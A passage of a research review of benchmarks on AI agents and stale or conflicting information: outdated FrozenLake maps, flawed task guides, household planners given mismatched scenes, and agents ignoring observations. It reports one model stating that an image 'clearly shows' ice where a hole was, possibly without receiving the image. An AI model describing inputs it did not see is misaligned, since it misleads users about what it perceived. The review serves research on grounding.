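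The memory column also doesn't measure stale memory specifically. There are 187 stale-memory questions but only 108 memory questions, so at least 79 stale-memory questions fall into other categories. Some memory questions have little to do with outdated values. For example, one about a session on an old 3D file format asks which compiler error the agent never tried to fix. Liu and colleagues do not report a separate error rate for the 187 stale-memory questions, though it would be the most direct result on outdated information from the terminal sessions.

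File snapshots can confirm some of GPT-5.4's answers, such as whether a file changed between two commands, but not its answers about hypothetical events. One question about the LoRA session is what the next run would most likely have done if the agent had renamed the setting to "lora_alpha" instead of deleting it. The stored answer, that the run would have succeeded, is plausible, but nobody ran that version.

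GPT-5.5's low error rate on memory questions suggests that few of the stored answers to them are wrong, unless the two OpenAI models tend to make the same mistakes. The stored answers to the uncertainty questions are more doubtful. GPT-5.5 and o3 each got 24 of these questions wrong, and if they missed mostly the same ones, it would be worth checking the stored answers before blaming the models.

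Liu and colleagues conclude from these questions that the best models wrongly commit to an answer about a quarter of the time. But in both terminal sessions they print, the correct reply to the uncertainty question is "contradicted", which means at least some questions in this category can be answered definitively from the log. A model could get those wrong by being too cautious, so the 23.1% doesn't measure only overconfidence.

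The error rate on uncertainty questions also rises more than the rate in other categories as the number of commands before the question increases. In most other categories, the rate stays level or rises only slightly.

### What longer reasoning changed

Liu and colleagues tested whether more reasoning helps by giving GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the terminal questions at five reasoning settings each. This is a better comparison than the one between different models, although they don't state whether the runs without reasoning had the 256-token limit. The table converts their reported accuracy into error rates.

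| Reasoning | GPT-5.5, memory | GPT-5.5, uncertainty | Sonnet 4.6, memory | Sonnet 4.6, uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 19.2% | 12.0% | 41.3% |
| Low | 0.9% | 22.1% | 11.1% | 35.6% |
| Medium | 2.8% | 23.1% | 11.1% | 36.5% |
| High | 0.9% | 15.7% | 9.3% | 38.5% |
| Highest | 0.9% | 21.4% | 8.3% | 35.6% |

On memory questions, GPT-5.5's errors fell from 17 to 1 at the low reasoning setting and did not fall further with more reasoning. Sonnet's errors fell gradually, from 13 to 9. Sonnet improved more on perceptual questions, which ask about details in the log. Its error rate on those fell from 25.7% to 9.5%. In the gridworld's causal levels, however, longer reasoning did not reliably help and often made Sonnet worse.

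Uncertainty questions show no such steady improvement. GPT-5.5 did best at the high reasoning setting, with 15.7% wrong, compared with 23.1% in the main results. Liu and colleagues suggest that reasoning mostly makes models less willing to withhold an answer. The evidence for this is thin, since GPT-5.5 made only four more errors at the medium setting than without reasoning (24 versus 20), and Sonnet made fewer errors at every reasoning setting than without reasoning.

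## Outdated maps in a changing ice field: SpatialSTALE

*When Memory Lies* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) introduces SpatialSTALE, a benchmark built on FrozenLake, a simple game about crossing a frozen lake. The model gets the current state of the lake and a written map, but some cells have changed since the map was made. A model that relies on an outdated record gives a wrong answer in HalluWorld, but in SpatialSTALE it can also step into a hole and die. SpatialSTALE tests how a model acts on outdated information, whereas *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses questions to test outdated personal memories.

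In the standard game, Gymnasium's *Frozen Lake*, each cell is the start, the goal, frozen ice or a hole. The player moves up, down, left or right, and the game ends when the player reaches the goal or falls into a hole. The ice is slippery by default, so a move can carry the player sideways. Sun and Zhang don't say whether they turned slipping off, but they almost certainly did, because one of their models made 250 attempts without dying.

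The lake is an 8-by-8 grid, and about a quarter of its cells start as holes. With cells written as (row, column), the agent starts at (0,0) in the top left corner and has to reach (7,7) in the bottom right. The shortest possible route takes 14 moves, and the attempt times out after 50.

The stored map has 64 entries, one for each cell, such as "SAFE at (2,5): Frozen ice - safe to walk". A program writes them from the original lake, so every entry starts out true. The program then changes the lake in one of three ways, always leaving a route to the goal:

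- Scattered changes affect cells across the whole lake before the agent sets off, and make 9.4% of the entries stale on average (about 6 of 64).
- Clustered changes affect neighbouring cells, also before the start, and make 14.1% stale (about 9 of 64).
- Ongoing changes happen during the crossing. At every fifth step there is a 70% chance that two cells change, and 14.3% of the entries are stale by the end.

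### One move on a changed lake

Sun and Zhang print short traces of GPT-4o on a lake with clustered changes. In one, the agent has the full stored map and stands at (4,4) after eight moves. Its map marks the cell below, (5,4), as safe. That cell has since thawed, and the current observation lists it as "(5,4)=H", where H stands for hole.

Of the agent's four possible moves, GPT-4o chose down, which brought it closer to the goal but killed it, because there was a hole at (5,4). Moving left would also have killed it, since another example from the same lake shows that (4,3) had thawed. Moving up would have taken it back to the ice it had just crossed. The paper does not show what was to the right.

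In a second run, a filter had removed the entry for (5,4) from the map. The agent made the same first eight moves, then went around the hole and reached the goal on move 26. In a third run, the agent had no stored map. It avoided a hole at (3,5) but wandered, and ran out of its 50 moves at (6,6), two moves from the goal.

The agent doesn't have to calculate where the holes are, as it may have to for objects in River Field. In text mode, it receives a list of all the cells in the current lake before every move, and this list is always correct. Under the conflict policy, the current observation overrides the stored map. But the paper does not give the wording of the navigation prompt, so it is unclear whether the model was told that its map might be out of date.

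### Checking the map against the lake

In a separate test before the crossing, the model receives the stored map and the current lake and labels each map entry as valid or stale. The map is always text, but the current lake is either text or an image with colour-coded cells and printed coordinates.

Sun and Zhang score this audit with F1. Precision (P) is the share of flagged entries that are stale, and recall (R) is the share of stale entries that the model flags. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), so it is high only if both are high. With scattered changes in text, GPT-4o had a precision of 85.6%, a recall of 98.4% and an F1 of 0.914. On a lake with six stale entries, a model with these scores would find nearly all of them and wrongly flag about one valid entry.

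The audit comprised 1,800 runs across six models, 50 lakes, three kinds of change and two input formats. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6-Plus are closed models, while GLM-5.1, InternVL3-2B and InternVL3-8B have downloadable weights. With text input, the closed models and GLM-5.1 all averaged above 0.88, while the two small InternVL3 models averaged about 0.22 and 0.31.

### Deaths with and without the old map

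Four of the models then tried to cross the lakes in text mode. For each kind of change and each way of handling the map, a model made five attempts on each of the 50 lakes, or 250 attempts. The four models made 12,000 attempts in total.

The table gives the results for clustered changes, with deaths first and successes second. The remaining attempts timed out. "Self-check" means the model reviewed the whole map once before setting off and removed any entries it considered wrong. OMCD is the more thorough filter described below.

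| Model | No map | Full old map | Self-check | OMCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.0% / 28.8% | 74.4% / 14.4% | 66.0% / 16.0% | 31.6% / 32.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.0% / 53.6% | 49.6% / 40.4% | 34.8% / 48.8% | 31.2% / 49.6% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 8.0% / 80.0% | 12.0% / 80.0% | 10.0% / 78.0% | 10.0% / 82.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.6% / 83.2% | 21.6% / 74.8% | 10.0% / 83.2% | 10.0% / 83.2% |

GPT-4o died 2.7 times as often with the full old map as with no map. The paper gives no confidence intervals for these death rates. If all 250 attempts were independent, the 95% intervals would be about 69% to 79% with the map and 23% to 34% without it. Attempts on the same lake probably tend to end the same way, which would make the real intervals wider. Even if each lake counted only once, they would be about 61% to 84% and 17% to 42%, and still wouldn't overlap.

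The claim that GPT-4o dies more than twice as often with the old map is true only for clustered changes. With scattered changes, it died in 46.8% of attempts with the map and 29.2% without it. With ongoing changes, the rates were 52.4% with the map and 36.8% without it. Across all three kinds of change, it died about 1.8 times as often with the map.

Models died more often with the old map in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and kind of change, though the size of the difference varied. The exception was GLM-5.1 with ongoing changes, which died 8 times with the map and 12 times without it.

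When asked directly in the audit, GPT-4o identified almost every stale entry in text, with an F1 above 0.91 for clustered changes. But when asked to choose a move using the same map and lake, it still stepped into holes. It could detect the conflict but apparently often failed to check for it while navigating.

### Deaths as a measure of misplaced trust

A death is not itself a hallucination under Liu and colleagues' definition, because stepping into a hole is an action, not a claim. The agent might have believed the cell was safe, misread the coordinates or planned badly. HalluWorld's question-based scoring has the same weakness.

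GPT-4o died in 28.0% of the attempts without a map, where trusting an outdated map could not have been the cause. If the old map left GPT-4o's other mistakes unchanged, it caused the 46.4-percentage-point increase in deaths in the attempts that included it.

Part of this difference comes from timeouts. According to the main table, GPT-4o ran out of moves in 43.2% of attempts without a map and 11.2% with the old map, though an appendix puts the first figure at about 32%. An agent that runs out of moves avoids dying, but it hasn't shown that it can cross safely. Among attempts that ended at the goal or in a hole, GPT-4o fell into a hole 84% of the time with the old map and 49% without a map, so by this count the old map made death 1.7 times as likely.

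Sun and Zhang also use the number of moves before death to distinguish two causes of death. With the old map, GPT-4o's fatal attempts lasted 8.5 moves on average and Claude's lasted 7.8, while their successful attempts lasted about 14.5. Sun and Zhang attribute the early deaths to the map leading the agent straight into a hole. Without a map, Claude's fatal attempts lasted 16.1 moves on average, which they attribute to long exploration that eventually ends in an "unobserved hole".

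But in text mode the agent gets a complete list of cells before every move, so no hole is hidden from it. Deaths without a map are therefore better described as errors in reading the grid or planning a route. An early death also doesn't prove that the agent trusted its map, since an agent that headed straight for the goal and ignored every hole would die early too. Qwen's fatal attempts were shorter without a map (4.4 moves) than with the old one (6.8).

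A more direct measure would be the share of deaths that occurred in cells the map wrongly marked as safe. Sun and Zhang write that GPT-4o almost always died within 15 moves by walking into a newly thawed hole, but they do not report separate death counts for these holes and for holes the map marked correctly.

### Removing stale entries before the crossing

The OMCD filter uses the audit as a preparatory step. It divides the 64 entries into batches of up to ten and prompts the model to identify the entries in each batch that conflict with the current lake. It deletes those entries and passes the rest to the same model, which then navigates. If the lake changes during the crossing, the filter checks the original map again.

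In text mode, removing the few map entries GPT-4o had flagged cut its death rate from 74.4% to 31.6%, close to the 28.0% it had with no map. The length of the map was therefore not the main problem, since GPT-4o still received most of the entries.

The self-check uses the same question but covers the whole map in one query, and it helped GPT-4o much less than OMCD did. Large batches probably explain part of this, since GPT-4o's F1 with scattered changes fell from 0.941 when it checked one entry at a time to 0.914 with batches of ten and 0.878 with batches of twenty. Claude benefited almost as much from the self-check as from OMCD.

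Sun and Zhang tested whether a better audit would make more attempts succeed by giving the filter perfect labels, so that it deleted every stale entry and nothing else. With clustered and ongoing changes, GPT-4o's success rate was 18 to 24 percentage points higher than with the full old map. It differed from the rate with OMCD by at most 2 points, which was not statistically significant. GPT-4o's own labels were already good, so there was little left to correct. Perfect labels also could not be expected to prevent the remaining deaths, since GPT-4o died in more than a quarter of the attempts with no map.

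Sun and Zhang conclude that the remaining problem is choosing safe moves. Their evidence is that whenever GPT-4o used OMCD and died in a changed cell under clustered changes, its audit of that lake had an F1 above 0.9. They infer that the filter had already removed the entry for the fatal cell. But an audit that finds eight of nine stale entries with no false alarms has an F1 of 0.94, and the missed entry could be the one for the fatal cell. In an appendix, they attribute most of the late deaths to missed entries. The comparison with perfect labels is better evidence for their conclusion.

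The table may contain a copying error in the GLM-5.1 results. For each of the three kinds of change, the model's success rate is the same with no map, with the self-check and with OMCD (88.4% for the first kind, 83.2% for the second and 93.2% for the third). Three separate sets of 250 attempts would rarely match this closely.

Even a well-filtered map helped little. GPT-4o succeeded slightly more often with OMCD than with no map, but Claude did better with no map for all three kinds of change. The agent can see the entire lake, so an accurate map adds nothing. Memory matters more when an agent can see only part of its surroundings. In *When Remembering and Planning are Worth it* (2026), simulated agents with very limited senses searched for food in a world that changed daily. Those that kept updating their memories and used them to plan routes were more efficient than agents with minimal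 memory, as long as change and uncertainty about their location were not too great.

### The same lakes as images

Qwen's audit was almost as accurate with images as with text, with an average F1 of 0.887, which shows that the images were readable. Claude's F1 fell by 0.134 and GPT-4o's by 0.598. GPT-4o's recall fell to about a third of its level in text, and roughly 30% of its responses on lakes with scattered changes included a statement that it could not reliably make out the cells.

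A filter that relies on this audit leaves many stale entries in the map, and the navigator can't easily correct them because it has trouble reading the same image. Sun and Zhang tested crossings with images in a smaller experiment, with 30 attempts per combination. GPT-4o reached the goal in 4 of 90 attempts across the three kinds of change with no map, 12 with the full old map and 14 with OMCD. Under the same three conditions, Claude succeeded in 17, 20 and 25 attempts, and it succeeded in 34 with the self-check. Qwen succeeded in 82, 77 and 83, so it had little to gain from a filter.

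GPT-4o therefore did somewhat better with an outdated map than with no map. On average, more than 85% of the map's entries were still correct, so the map may have been a better guide than an image the model can barely read. The paper reports only successes for these crossings, so the old map may also have led to more deaths.

GLM-5.1 had the lowest F1 of the four larger models, at 0.067. It flagged 4.5% of the "safe" entries whose cells had become holes and 5.0% of those whose cells were still safe. In one response, it claimed that the image "clearly shows" ice where there was a hole. Sun and Zhang conclude that it relied on the stored map and largely ignored the image.

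GLM-5.1 may not have received the image. The developer Z.AI's documentation page, *GLM-5.1*, lists text as the model's only input, and NVIDIA's *z-ai / glm5.1* describes its training data as text. Without the image, a model could not distinguish thawed cells from safe ones, so it would flag both at about the same rate. It would also struggle to cross the lake without a map, and GLM-5.1 failed in all 90 such attempts. Unless the team used a version that accepts images, this result is weak evidence of how GLM-5.1 weighs a picture against a map. Its descriptions of the image would still be false claims, and arguably worse ones if it never received an image to describe.

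### Results on newer models

The main finding, the test with perfect labels and the printed traces all come from GPT-4o, an old model. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026 (OpenAI, 2026), and OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists October 23, 2026 as the API shutdown date for the May 2024 version. The paper does not specify which version it used.

GPT-4o also navigates poorly when none of its information is outdated. Han, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Before We Trust Them*, asked models to draw a route on three fully visible text maps, 100 times each. GPT-4o succeeded in 80% of runs on the easiest map (95% interval 71% to 87%) and in none on the other two (0% to 4%). GPT-5 succeeded every time on all three (96% to 100%). *Beyond Prediction* (2026) reports success rates of 54% for GPT-4o, 77% for GPT-5 and 80% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet in ordinary FrozenLake.

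Newer OpenAI models would therefore probably die less often with no map. Sun and Zhang did not test any, so their results don't show whether an old map would still mislead these models. The closest evidence comes from the more recent models they did test. In text, across all three kinds of change, Qwen3.6-Plus died in 9.3% of attempts with the full old map and 4.0% without a map. Its death rate was about twice as high with the map, but still far lower than GPT-4o's. Claude Sonnet 4.6 died in 43.1% of attempts with the full old map and 22.9% without a map.

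## Guides and instructions that do not match the environment: MIRAGE and HEAL

The old map in SpatialSTALE only describes the lake. A guide or an instruction also sets out what the agent should do, and it normally comes from the user or operator, so the agent has more reason to follow it. *Beyond Blind Following* (Fu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that receive a flawed guide to a task. Its benchmark, MIRAGE, is unrelated to *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), another test of agent hallucinations. *HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) tests planners for household robots on instructions that don't fit the objects in the house.

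### How a guide goes wrong in MIRAGE

Three of MIRAGE's four domains are simulations. In the navigation domain, the agent follows roads across a 12-by-12 village map and sees only the 3-by-3 block of tiles around it. In the cooking domain, it collects ingredients from a farm, a store and several harbours, then prepares a dish. In the game domain, it passes through six levels, gathers materials for a weapon and fights a boss. The fourth domain consists of 450 tasks on websites from WebArena, an existing benchmark for web agents.

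A program solves each simulated task and turns the solution into a correct guide. Navigation guides use step counts ("move forward 3 tiles"), turns ("turn left at the first intersection") or landmarks, such as pines behind the agent on the right. For the web tasks, Fu and colleagues recorded their own successful attempts and wrote them up as steps.

They then introduce one of four kinds of flaw:

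- An incomplete guide lacks something the agent needs, such as where to find the ingredients.
- An underspecified guide is vague, for example a list of materials with no locations.
- An incorrect guide contains a false detail, such as a step count that is off by one or a recipe that doesn't produce a weapon.
- A misaligned guide no longer fits because the environment has changed, for example when roadworks close an intersection.

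Misaligned guides are the closest to stale information, but not all of them are stale. For example, Fu and colleagues put a recipe for a similar dish in this group, even though it was never right for the task.

They tested five models in the simulations: GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3-70B and two sizes of Qwen-3, all from 2025 or earlier. The main results come from ReAct agents, which alternate between written reasoning and actions. An agent succeeds if it reaches the destination, serves the right dish or beats the boss within the step limit.

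### Unripe corn at the farm

One printed example comes from a cooking task that needs corn. The guide sends the agent to the farm to harvest crops. There, the agent reads that the corn needs a few more days to ripen and can't be harvested yet. It goes to the store and reads that raw corn is in stock.

The agent now has all the feedback it needs, since corn from the store would work just as well. But it decides not to buy any because the guide calls for corn from the farm. It goes back to start on the other ingredients and plans to wait for the corn to ripen.

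The agent correctly identifies that the farm has no ripe corn and that the store has some, but it treats advice about where to find corn as a requirement to get it there. Under Liu and colleagues' definition, this is closer to a planning error than a hallucination.

Missing crops lowered success rates by 24 to 42 percentage points for four of the five models, compared with a correct guide. GPT-4.1-mini's success rate fell only from 98% to 92%. Leaving ingredient locations out of the guide had less effect, lowering success rates by at most 2 points for four of the models.

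### Success with correct, flawed and missing guides

The table gives navigation success rates for ReAct agents. It compares guides of the same form because some forms are much harder to follow than others, even when the guides are correct.

| Model | No guide | Step counts, correct | Step counts, some wrong | Step counts, road closed | Landmarks, correct | Landmarks, now winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
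| GPT-4.1-mini | 30% | 100% | 68% | 82% | 90% | 90% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 32% | 94% | 38% | 16% | 60% | 52% |
| Qwen-3-14B | 10% | 99% | 20% | 6% | 44% | 43% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1% | 90% | 13% | 5% | 15% | 17% |
| Qwen-3-235B | 32% | 97% | 34% | 10% | 50% | 56% |

An outdated guide did little harm if the route it described still worked. In the winter condition, the guide describes the village in summer, with green firs, but the agent sees the firs covered in snow. Fu and colleagues show a run in which an agent notices snow-covered firs in the right place, decides they aren't the firs in the guide and walks past the turn. But success rates barely changed overall, so this mistake can't have been typical.

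A closed road hurt performance far more for every model except GPT-4.1-mini. Two models did much worse with the outdated guide than with no guide. The guide may have misled them, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect, because Fu and colleagues ran the no-guide condition only on unchanged maps, and a map with a closed road may be harder for any agent.

The comparison is cleaner for guides with wrong step counts, because the map stays the same. All five models did at least slightly better with these guides than with none. The guides also mention landmarks at the turns, which the agent can use to spot a wrong count.

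On the websites, Fu and colleagues tested GPT-4o with guides that got the names of links and buttons slightly wrong, such as "All Orders" for "Orders". An agent would face the same problem if a site had changed its labels since the guide was written. On all four sites, GPT-4o did better with these guides than with no guide, but worse than with correct ones. On the Reddit site, for example, it succeeded in 11% of tasks with no guide, 56% with the wrong labels and 87% with a correct guide.

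People had trouble with outdated guides too. Five participants tried a sample of the tasks, and their navigation success fell from 96% with correct guides to 78% with misaligned ones.

Fu and colleagues' averages for misaligned navigation guides are too low. For all five models, they match the sum of seven results divided by eight instead of seven. GPT-4.1-mini's ReAct results also seem to come from 50 tasks per condition, not the stated 100. All 28 of its percentages are even, and two of its standard errors, 18.2 and 20.5 points, are larger than ten groups of tasks could produce.

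### Recovery after the guide fails

Fu and colleagues place the roadworks on the guide's route, so an agent that reaches the destination has almost certainly found a way around them. By this measure, GPT-4.1-mini recovered in 82% of attempts with step counts, while the other models did so in 5% to 16%.

Recovery also depended on how the agent was set up. In the Plan-and-Solve version, where one prompt produces the next step of a plan and a separate ReAct agent carries it out, GPT-4.1-mini's success on closed roads was only 5%. A third version, Reflexion, allows up to three attempts, and after each one the model writes notes on what went wrong. This raised success to just 84%, so most of the failures persisted even with a fresh start.

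The game has the clearest case of agents not using an available correction. The guide gives an invalid recipe for the weapon, but the agent can list all the valid recipes at any time with a single action. GPT-4.1-mini won 70% of games with a correct guide, 12% with the wrong recipe and 16% with no guide. Its win rate with the wrong recipe was still 12% when it had three attempts. The other four models did better with the wrong recipe than with no guide, presumably because the rest of the guide was still useful.

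Fu and colleagues also sort GPT-4.1-mini's failures by cause. They label one cause "misguided" in the chart, but describe the matching item in the text as a failure to follow correct guidance, which is nearly the opposite. The breakdown is therefore weak evidence of how often the agent trusted a bad guide.

### How HEAL sets an instruction against a scene

Each planner in HEAL receives a task description and a list of the objects in the scene, with the current and possible states of each object. It outputs a set of goals in a formal notation, such as "washing machine: on" or "soap inside washing machine". Another program would normally turn these goals into actions, but HEAL omits that step.

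Chakraborty and colleagues start from tasks in two household simulators, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR, and alter them in four ways to make 2,574 prompts:

- They add up to three absent objects to the task description without changing its purpose, as in "Find the basket of clothes past the microwave".
- They remove an object that the task requires from the scene list.
- They replace names in the scene list with synonyms, such as "pail" for "bucket".
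- They replace the whole scene list with one from an unrelated scene, so that nothing the task requires is there.

A planner hallucinates if its goals include an object that isn't on the list or a state that isn't allowed. Chakraborty and colleagues measure this in two ways. Suppose they remove the soap and the washing machine from a laundry scene, and the planner's goals include the clothes, the basket and the washing machine. The first measure is 33%, because one of the three objects in the goals is absent from the scene. The second is 50%, because one of the two removed objects appears in the goals.

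The next table uses the second measure and gives results from VirtualHome for a selection of the 12 models.

| Model | Absent object added to task | Required object removed | Synonyms in scene list | Unrelated scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B-Instruct | 72.7% | 47.6% | 17.1% | 70.7% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 60.5% | 36.6% | 27.4% | 66.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.5% | 31.1% | 27.0% | 60.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.2% | 45.5% | 36.6% | 40.1% |
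| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 0.2% | 50.9% | 7.8% | 61.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no thinking | 5.2% | 39.0% | 20.0% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0% | 8.3% | 7.2% | 20.1% |

The larger models mostly ignored a microwave that the instruction mentioned but the task didn't need, so they weren't simply copying every noun in the instruction. But they often kept an absent object in the plan if the task depended on it. In BEHAVIOR, where the instructions are closer to the goals the planner has to write, no model exceeded 26% on unrelated scenes.

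Chakraborty and colleagues also tried correcting three small models by naming the absent objects and asking for a revised plan. This almost eliminated the added objects. For example, Llama-3-8B's rate fell from 60.5% to zero. With unrelated scenes, the three models still mentioned 25% to 42% of the absent objects after the correction, down from 66% to 71%. Telling the models only that the plan was inconsistent with the scene left the rate above 55%.

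Avoiding absent objects doesn't guarantee a sensible plan. Asked to turn on a washing machine in a scene with only a bathroom and a shower, one planner turned on the shower. Chakraborty and colleagues say that a planner should make no plan when a required object is missing. In scenes unrelated to the task, Gemini 2.0 Flash declined or gave an empty plan in 74% of its answers without hallucinations, and Mistral Large did so in 17%.

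### Newer measurements

The models in HEAL are now old, and the only new results on its prompts cover two of its small models. *3D-VCD* (2026) uses the prompts with added objects to test a method for reducing hallucinations. Without the method, 4.1% of the objects Qwen-14B mentioned were absent. In HEAL, the figures were 26.4% in VirtualHome and 15.8% in BEHAVIOR. The set-ups probably differ, so the comparison doesn't show a change over time.

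*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) presents a separate benchmark, tested on more recent models. It pairs 1,250 photographs from robotics datasets with 6,069 instructions that a robot should not carry out as given. Of these instructions, 1,250 name an object that isn't in the photograph. Six models, including GPT 5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, declined or asked for clarification in 41.3% of these cases on average and proposed an action in the rest.

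The true rate of unjustified action may be lower. Some of GPT 5.4's plans began by searching for the object, which is reasonable if it could be outside the picture, but Yeke and colleagues count these plans as failures. The labels also depend on Claude Sonnet 4.6's descriptions of the photographs, which may contain mistakes.

GPT 5.4 declined less often at higher reasoning settings. Similarly, Gemini 2.5 Flash mentioned more objects that were missing from the scene in HEAL with thinking on, both when a required object was gone and when the scene was unrelated.

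The wording of the prompt mattered far more. In a sample of 1,000 instructions from all categories, GPT 5.4 Mini declined 15.4% with the standard prompt and 88.3% when the prompt presented declining as a valid response. The models could therefore recognise many of the problems but tended to follow the instructions anyway. However, every instruction in the benchmark should be declined, so a model that always declined would get a perfect score. Yeke and colleagues don't report how often the new prompt made models decline instructions they could have carried out.

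### What an instruction can settle

HalluWorld (Liu et al.) lets the agent's observations override a notice board, which is easy to accept because nobody has asked the agent to obey the board. An instruction such as "Put the knives in the dishwasher" is different because it combines a request with an implied claim that there is a dishwasher. Users have the final say on what they want, but the implied claim can still be false.

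The paper on the definition of hallucination gives a similar example, in which a user asks a web agent to click "Submit" but the page has only "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel" buttons. Liu and colleagues set the policy that instructions cannot override reality, so an agent that refers to a Submit button hallucinates even though the user mentioned one. An agent that clicks "Confirm Payment" has probably done what the user meant.

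A sensible policy for handling conflicts would have the model take its goal from the user and rely on current observations for what is in view. For anything out of view, the user's word may be the best evidence available. If a planner receives a list of objects in one room and the user mentions a washing machine that isn't on it, the machine may well be in another room. One small model in HEAL reasoned similarly, writing that the machine was "implied because the task involves loading clothes into it". Chakraborty and colleagues count its plan as a hallucination because they treat the list as complete, which is fair only if the planner knows the list is complete.

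If the list of objects is complete, planning to use a missing washing machine is a grounding error, even if the user clearly asked for it. Several other results that count against the models are not grounding errors. A planner that writes "bucket" for an object listed as "pail" has the right object, although a program that matches names exactly would fail to find it. In another example from HEAL, the user asks the robot not to bump into a printer that isn't there. The planner adds the goal of not touching the printer, which any robot in that room would meet because there is no printer to touch. Turning on the shower is a bad plan, but it isn't a grounding error because the shower exists.

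The same distinction applies to GPT 5.4's failures in the photographs. Yeke and colleagues found 964 cases in which it guessed what the user wanted, picking one of several possible targets without asking. In another 430, it invented a target that wasn't in the scene, which is clearly a grounding error.

MIRAGE's success rates don't separate failures caused by false beliefs from other failures. The agent that walks past the snow-covered firs is wrong about where it is, while the agent that refuses to buy corn knows where the corn is, but both count as failures. Following an outdated guide also isn't a mistake until the agent has some sign that the guide is wrong. For example, an agent with a 3-by-3 view has good reason to walk towards a closed road it can't see yet.

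Telling an agent to be suspicious of its guide can also make it less successful. Fu and colleagues gave agents a hint about the likely flaw and an example of how to recover from it. Success rose from 48% to 60% in cooking tasks where ingredients were missing from the kitchen, but fell from 8% to 6% on closed roads. With correct cooking guides, it fell from 65% to 58% because agents sometimes second-guessed correct steps.

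## Agents that keep an earlier belief after seeing it fail

An agent can hold on to a wrong belief that came from its own reasoning a moment earlier, or from notes it saved months ago, rather than from an outside source such as a notice, map or guide. To study this, researchers have to find out what the agent believes, which in practice means what it answers, or would probably answer, when they ask.

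### One hundred ignored observations

Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, studied agents in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as putting a clean apple in the fridge. In one example, an agent needs a knife and goes to a countertop. The simulator lists a knife there, but in its next written thought the agent says it still needs to find one, and it searches elsewhere. Wang and colleagues call this observational neglect and report that it is the main failure in unsuccessful runs.

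They collected 100 such cases, some from agents trained to imitate expert runs and others from agents trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. For each case, they wrote a yes-or-no question about the fact the agent had ignored. They asked the model this question before the action that led to the observation, between the action and the observation, and after the observation.

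They did not wait for a written answer. Before a language model produces a word, it gives every candidate word a score, called a logit. Wang and colleagues took the score for "yes" minus the score for "no", which they call s. Some questions push a model towards one answer whatever has happened, so they also measured this difference with no history in the prompt, b, and subtracted it. Their final measure is

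A = y(s − b),

where y is +1 if the true answer is "yes" and −1 if it is "no". A positive A therefore means that the model leans towards the truth.

The results are plotted without the numbers, so the values below are invented. The question is "Is there a knife on the countertop?", the true answer is "yes", and b is −0.5.

| Moment | s | A |
|---|---|---|
| Before going to the countertop | −0.4 | +0.1 |
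| After going, before the observation | −3.5 | −3.0 |
| After reading that a knife is there | −2.5 | −2.0 |

In this example, "no" is about 33 times as likely as "yes" just before the observation and about 12 times as likely just after it. The observation moves the belief towards the truth but doesn't change the answer.

On average across the 100 cases, A was close to zero before the action, clearly negative after it, and slightly higher but still negative after the observation. Wang and colleagues call this belief inertia.

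The agents held no strong belief until they acted, so they seem to have predicted the action's result and then kept that prediction. If the knife was on the countertop all along, the belief was false from the start rather than outdated, so belief inertia is a broader problem than stale information.

The negative final value is less informative than it looks because Wang and colleagues chose cases in which the agent's next thought ignored the observation. In a separate check, the probe agreed with the agent's next thought 96% of the time when the thought implied "no" and 92% when it implied "yes", so a wrong belief after the observation was almost guaranteed. The two earlier measurements are more informative because they show when the wrong belief appeared.

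Subtracting b also makes A harder to interpret. If the true answer is "yes", s is +1 and b is +2, the model still answers "yes", but A is −1. A negative A means that the history has pushed the model away from the truth, not necessarily that the model believes something false.

Long prompts do not explain why agents ignore what they observe. When Wang and colleagues cut the history to the last two turns, which still included the ignored observation, 95% of the cases still showed belief inertia.

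### Correcting the belief from outside

Wang and colleagues then added a description of the household's true state to the prompt. On the same cases, A became positive for both kinds of agent, and the agents completed more of the tasks. The researchers conclude that the agents could have succeeded if they had updated their beliefs.

This is reasonable, but the full description of the household may also have helped the agent find objects it had not yet seen. A stricter test would have repeated only the ignored observation in plain words.

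The proposed remedy, Estimate-Verify-Update (EVU), doesn't need the true state. After each action, the agent writes what it expected to happen, compares this with the observation, and writes a short summary of the current situation. It chooses its next action from that summary. In the knife example, the agent would note that it had expected no knife, that the observation lists one, and that the next step is to pick up the knife.

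The table gives success rates without and with EVU on tasks unlike those in training. ScienceWorld is a text simulation of school science experiments.

| Agent | ALFWorld | VirtualHome | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, ReAct prompt | 47.6% → 49.8% | 12.8% → 13.6% | 57.8% → 60.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, imitation | 20.1% → 33.6% | 8.0% → 25.6% | 11.2% → 24.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, imitation | 50.7% → 56.7% | 20.0% → 34.4% | 13.7% → 45.3% |
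| Qwen2.5-3B, reinforcement learning | 70.8% → 79.1% | 24.8% → 36.0% | 52.8% → 70.8% |

EVU helped in every comparison, but it helped most in the small models that Wang and colleagues trained to use it. DeepSeek V3.2, a much larger model that only received new instructions, completed about three more of the 134 tasks in ALFWorld.

Extra reasoning alone doesn't explain the gain. When DeepSeek V3.2 reflected several times before acting, without EVU, it succeeded in 46.3% of ALFWorld tasks and used more reasoning tokens than with EVU.

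Shorter prompts may account for much more of EVU's gain, since its summary replaces most of the history. MEM1, which compresses the history but does not check expectations, scored 64.9% on the ScienceWorld tasks in the table. EVU's score in that comparison is 70.8%, from the Qwen2.5-3B agent trained with reinforcement learning. If MEM1 used the same model, compression alone would account for 12 of the 18 points that EVU added.

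In the formulas that Wang and colleagues give, the agent also already has the observation when it writes down what it expected, so the estimate is not a true prediction. Writing it down may still help the agent notice a mismatch, but the agent could also adjust its "expectation" to fit what it has just read.

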